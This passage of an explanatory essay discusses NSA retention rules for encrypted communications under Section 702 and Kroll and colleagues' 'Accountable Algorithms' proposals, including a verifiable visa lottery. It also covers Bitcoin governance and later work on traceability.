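Congress adopted a similar exception in December 2014. Section 309 of an intelligence authorisation act barred agencies from keeping Americans' incidentally collected communications for more than five years, with several exceptions. One was for any communication that was "enciphered or reasonably believed to have a secret meaning". Section 309 applied to surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which covers spying outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, so it did not change the rules Kroll had discussed.

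Erwin argued in his Just Security article *The Latest Rules on How Long NSA Can Keep Americans’ Encrypted Data* that Congress had taken the exception from the Section 702 procedures. He favoured the broad reading and thought that the NSA was collecting, or planned to collect, whole types of encrypted traffic. He reasoned that the agency could not search the text of an encrypted email for a target's address. But the NSA could still pick out many encrypted emails by sender or recipient, because email encryption usually leaves the addresses readable. The permissive wording is good evidence of what the agency could keep, but weak evidence of mass collection.

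The rule for domestic messages later became stricter. *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) no longer includes the exception for technical databases, and none of its exceptions for domestic messages mentions encryption. The director must decide on each message separately and find both that the sender or recipient was a proper target and that one of the remaining exceptions applies. The NSA must also report every such decision, and the court receives notice of it. Kroll's main claim, about messages between people within the United States, is no longer true of these rules.

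The NSA can still keep messages between Americans and people abroad for longer if they appear to be encrypted. It can normally keep such messages for five years after the court's approval for that round of collection expires. If they appear to be encrypted, it can keep them for as long as they are useful for code-breaking, and then for five years after decrypting them. Suppose an American emails a friend in Toronto, and the NSA collects the message under an approval that expires in April 2025. If the message was unencrypted, the NSA would normally have to delete it by April 2030. If it was encrypted and the NSA broke the code in 2040, the NSA could keep it until 2045.

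Encryption can also make the stricter domestic rule harder to apply. The NSA must destroy a domestic message "upon recognition", but it might not recognise one if the sender has hidden their location as well as the text. Under the 2024 procedures, the NSA presumes that a person whose location is unknown is not an American unless the circumstances suggest otherwise. Someone in Ohio who uses an anonymity network could therefore lose a protection they would have with an ordinary connection.

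The court found the 2025 procedures very similar to those of 2024, and none of the changes it discussed concerned encryption. Lawmakers said the court approved another year of collection in March 2026. That order was still unpublished in June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), so the public could not check whether the rule on encrypted messages had changed.

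Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection can continue under the existing court orders until 17 March 2027. In November some members of Congress were trying to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, possibly through the annual defence bill, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics wanted major reforms first. The critics' best-known demand is that officials get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. A warrant requirement alone would not shorten how long the NSA can keep the encrypted messages.

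## From the posts to the papers

The NSA's 2024 rules on keeping messages are public, but an American who emails a friend abroad cannot check whether the agency followed them in her case. *Accountable Algorithms*, the 2017 law review article that Kroll wrote with Felten and five others, is about this kind of problem. Kroll and his colleagues wanted organisations to be able to prove that a computer had followed its rule, even when they had good reason to keep the rule or the data secret.

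### Why publishing the code is not enough

Kroll and his co-authors argued that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to make automated decisions accountable. Legal scholars had been asking for more transparency in these decisions for twenty years, and publishing the code was the obvious way to provide it.

Disclosing source code is insufficient partly because code is hard to read. "Accountable Algorithms" gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library also involved in the Debian case. The flaw came from a common programming error, yet it went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read, and the best commercial tools for finding that type of error missed it too. Deliberate flaws can also escape readers. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, for example by miscounting votes.

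As in Felten's airport example, a reader of the code still cannot tell what the program did in a particular case. The program's behaviour can depend on the time of day or on other software on the same computer. If it uses machine learning, the code contains only the method of learning, and the rule comes from the data. Officials can also edit the logs of what the program did.

Testing has limits too, because there are about 10¹⁸ ways to answer a form with 60 yes-or-no questions, and a computer that tried a million a second would need some 36,500 years to finish. It is also impossible to write a program that examines any other program and always determines correctly whether it has a given property. H. G. Rice proved this in 1953 for every non-trivial property of what programs do. But people can still prove things about a program if its designers made it easy to check, so Kroll and colleagues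 concluded that designers must plan for accountability from the start.

Publishing a program's code is often unnecessary because its owner can prove some facts about the program without showing it to anyone. This is useful where openness would do harm. A tax agency that published the signs of fraud it looks for would help cheats avoid them, and a lender that published its data would expose its customers' finances.

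### A visa lottery that outsiders could check

The article's central idea is procedural regularity, which means that a decision followed a rule fixed in advance and applied the same way to everyone. Kroll and colleagues connected it to the American legal principle of due process, which forbids governments from making up rules for individual cases. They set four conditions. The same rule must produce every decision, and the organisation must record that rule before it knows who the decisions will be about. An overseer who has the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision. If the rule needs random numbers, no interested party may control them.

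Their main example was the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department offers 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. A computer puts the applicants from each region in random order, and the department selects from the top of each list, up to the region's quota. Some applicants suspect that the department favours people it likes. Winners can face reprisals from people who take the visa as evidence that they secretly work for the United States. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors produced incorrect results.

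Publishing the program would not remove the suspicion. The program took its random numbers from the operating system, so every run gave a different list, and a corrupt official could rerun it until a friend won. A friend with a 1% chance in each run would have a more than 99% chance of winning at least once in 500 runs, and each list would look genuine. The department could not publish the applications either, because applicants want privacy.

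The redesign that Kroll and colleagues proposed works roughly like this:

1. Before anyone applies, the department publishes cryptographic commitments to its program and to a random number of its own. It can no longer rewrite the program after seeing who has applied.
2. When applications close, it publishes a commitment to all of them. It can no longer alter an application to suit the draw.
3. At a public ceremony, outsiders draw a second random number. The program combines the two numbers into a seed, and a pseudorandom number generator turns the seed into all the random numbers that the lottery needs. The department cannot steer the seed because it fixed its own number first. The outsiders cannot steer it because the department's number is still secret.
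4. The department runs the program, announces the result and publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which is a proof that a statement about secret data is true which reveals nothing else about the data. This rules out a false result. It also exposes a department that committed to a worthless file instead of a working program.

If f is the program, x the applications, s the seed and z the result, the proof shows that z = f(x, s). Anyone can check the proof without seeing f or x. If somebody goes to court, a judge can order the department to open its commitments and can confirm that it has produced the original files.

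The seed is the most delicate part. An employee of an American lottery association was convicted of installing software on the computer that drew the winning numbers, and had used that software to buy winning tickets. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes new random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because the same agency standardised Dual EC, the generator that the NSA allegedly rigged. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggested mixing numbers from several sources, perhaps including a PIN from each applicant. With a suitable mixing method, the seed is unpredictable if even one contributor chooses at random.

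Two kinds of cheating remain possible. The department could commit to a program that breaks the law, so an oversight body still has to compare the program with the statute. It could also add invented applicants before committing and give their winning places to anyone it liked. If it added 10,000 false applicants to ten million real ones, it would gain about 50 visas to hand out, ignoring the regional quotas, and the zero-knowledge proof would still be valid. Kroll and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote and pointed to research on secure voting for ways to prevent it.

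Felten's 2012 airport scheme already combined a commitment with public dice, but the TSA had to reveal its secret number every evening. Zero-knowledge proofs let an organisation keep both its rule and its data secret. The article credits this approach to Kroll's 2015 doctoral dissertation.

In the dissertation's version, an authority such as a tax office applies a secret policy to each person's data and puts proofs in a public log. Kroll had considered only how to catch a cheating authority, and Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018) found in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* that anyone could falsely accuse an honest one. They added signed messages and a commitment by each person to their own data. A computer-checked proof then showed that an outside judge could identify whoever had cheated, provided the judge could find out whether the result was right. They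 left out the protocol's random number generation, so their proof does not cover a lottery.

### What the posts and the article share

Kroll's Debian post and the article both make the point that people may not notice a flaw in code they are free to read. In April 2014, seven months after the post, he and Felten also wrote about this problem in a Scientific American piece on Heartbleed, which the article cites. In the post, Kroll defended openness because it let people find the cause of a mistake years later, and he offered no substitute for it. The article proposes a different remedy, evidence that does not depend on strangers reading the code.

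That evidence would not have helped Debian, because a commitment to the faulty version of OpenSSL would have proved only that everyone had the same faulty version. Software verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, might have caught the mistake if the specification had required the random data to affect the output. Kroll and colleagues discussed this technique but warned that verifying a whole program took a lot of work. Anyone who has a seed can reproduce what was generated from it. This made Debian's keys dangerous, but the visa lottery relies on it so that an auditor can repeat the draw.

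In both the voting post and the article, Kroll calls for results that people can check without trusting the machine. The article adds a way to check which program produced them. Kroll and his colleagues noted that many places had used updated, uncertified voting software instead of the version inspectors had approved. A lawsuit in Ohio concerned updates made immediately before the 2012 presidential election, weeks after the voting post. With a published commitment to the approved version, officials could prove they had used it.

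However, a proof of correct counting could not replace the paper ballots that the voting post's authors looked for. If a touchscreen records a vote for Smith as a vote for Jones, the machine commits to the wrong vote. A proof that it added up the recorded votes correctly would still be valid, but it would not reveal the error.

Kroll's NSA post and the article both deal with legal language that can be read in more than one way. In the post, Kroll treated this ambiguity as a danger because the agency could choose the reading that let it keep more. In the article, Kroll and colleagues also saw benefits in vague laws. Legislators may need vagueness to get a majority, to allow for circumstances they cannot foresee, or to let others experiment. Courts can then settle the meaning case by case.

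If the NSA had wanted a computer to delete messages automatically in 2013, a programmer would have had to choose between the narrow and the broad reading of the encryption exception without waiting for a court to interpret it, and the computer would have applied that choice to everyone. The article advises legislators to consider being more specific about automated decisions, and programmers to keep evidence that courts can review later. Such evidence could prove that the NSA's computer had followed the broad reading, but not that the broad reading was correct.

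These resemblances do not show that the article developed from the posts. Kroll had six co-authors, and Felten had been writing about accountable algorithms since 2012. Kroll's four posts contain nothing comparable to the article's proofs about secret rules or its legal analysis of discrimination.

### Who sets Bitcoin's rules

Freedom to Tinker also presented a paper that Kroll co-wrote, though he did not write the post. CITP's *Open-source Governance in Bitcoin* introduces a new paper by "Josh Kroll, Ian Davey, and I". The paper's only other author is Felten, so he wrote the post.

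Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Its users' computers keep a shared log of all payments, and people called miners compete to add new blocks of payments to it in return for new bitcoins. Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013) argued in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries* that people could govern Bitcoin, which many enthusiasts denied because they believed its rules were permanent. They wrote that its users had already changed the rules and would have to do so again. For example, the reward for mining was due to keep shrinking, and they expected that too few people would mine unless users kept the reward higher or made transaction fees compulsory.

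Felten mainly argues in the post that the lead developers of the reference software, which most people use or imitate, set the rules in practice. Their power is limited because anyone can "fork" the software by copying it and developing the copy differently. If enough people follow different rules, the currency splits, and someone who had one bitcoin then has one of each kind. A government could therefore pressure the developers, but users who disliked the result could switch to a fork.

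The paper's best example comes from 11 March 2013. A miner created a valid block that version 0.8 of the software accepted but version 0.7 rejected because of a bug, and the log split into two branches. Under Bitcoin's rules the longer branch, the 0.8 one, counted. The miners agreed to back the shorter branch instead, and some of them went back to the old software until that branch overtook the longer one. Miners who had earned rewards on the abandoned branch lost them.

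This shows that people could override the rules, but it is weaker evidence for Felten's claim about developers, because the miners made the decision. *The invisible politics of Bitcoin* (2016) supports the claim more strongly. It describes a highly technocratic system whose code ultimately relied on a small core of skilled developers.

The miners' decision also violated procedural regularity, because they made an exception after they could see who would lose from it. It was probably still sensible, since it brought everyone back to one log.

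### A consistent rule can still be unjust

The opposite case is the main objection to the article's method. If Congress told the State Department to reject every visa applicant over 60, the department could prove that it had applied the rule consistently. The proof would give those applicants strong evidence of how they had been treated, but it would not improve their chances of getting a visa.

Kroll and colleagues conceded that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. They defended it as a first step, because there is little point in examining a rule for fairness if nobody can tell whether officials used it. This is a good reason to start there, though examining the rule for fairness is much harder.

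They also argued that the same tools can prove some facts about what a rule contains. A lender could prove, without revealing its formula, that each applicant would have received the same score if the gender on the form had been different. But a formula that ignored gender and deducted points for short periods in a job would pass this test, even though women who had left jobs to have children would lose points. They discuss such proxies in the article and leave it to policymakers to decide which kinds of fairness a program must satisfy.

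American law gives organisations a reason to make that decision early. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because minority candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer needs strong evidence of legal liability before discarding results for this reason, but it did not object to designing an exam with fairness in mind. Kroll and colleagues concluded that it is safest to design a program to avoid discrimination, since correcting its results afterwards may be illegal.

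Machine learning makes the objection more pressing, because nobody writes the rule. A lender could commit to a trained model and prove that it had used the same model for every applicant, but the model might have learned from years of biased decisions. If the model keeps learning after each decision, two identical applicants might even face different rules on the same day. The article also acknowledges in a footnote that its methods can be inefficient for certain applications, so a regulator has to consider how much computation the proof it demands would require.

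A proof also achieves little if nobody acts on it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) builds on the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court or an oversight committee. The actor has to explain itself, and the forum can question it, judge it and perhaps punish it. By this definition, a lottery with flawless proofs is unaccountable if no forum will hear a complaint. Kroll and colleagues intended their evidence for courts and other overseers, but their technical tools cannot create such a forum where none exists.

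### Kroll's later papers

Kroll later wrote more directly about the people and choices behind a system. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) rejected the idea that algorithms are black boxes. He argued that because people design software for a purpose, others can always understand it at some level from its design and goals. When a system is opaque, powerful organisations may have made it so.

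This seems to conflict with the 2017 article, which states that machine learning can produce rules no human can explain. A footnote in the article suggests that both can be true, because choosing a system with such rules over one that people can interpret is itself a design decision. A bank may be unable to explain why its model refused a particular loan, but it can explain why it chose the model, what it wanted the model to predict and how its staff tested it.

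In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll set out a principle that covers explanations like these. Traceability requires an organisation to establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. A zero-knowledge proof that a rule gave a certain result would meet only part of this requirement, because the organisation would also need records of its design choices. Kroll had valued such records in the Debian post. This similarity suggests a connection between the post and the paper, but traceability differs from software transparency, which requires the records to be open to outsiders.

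Even complete records do not show that a choice was right. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software that AI agents help to write, notes that some technical standards define traceability as the degree to which each part of a product "establishes its reason for existing". But the records do not show whether that reason is good enough. In the Debian case, anyone can follow the recorded reasons for deleting the line, but deleting it was still a mistake.
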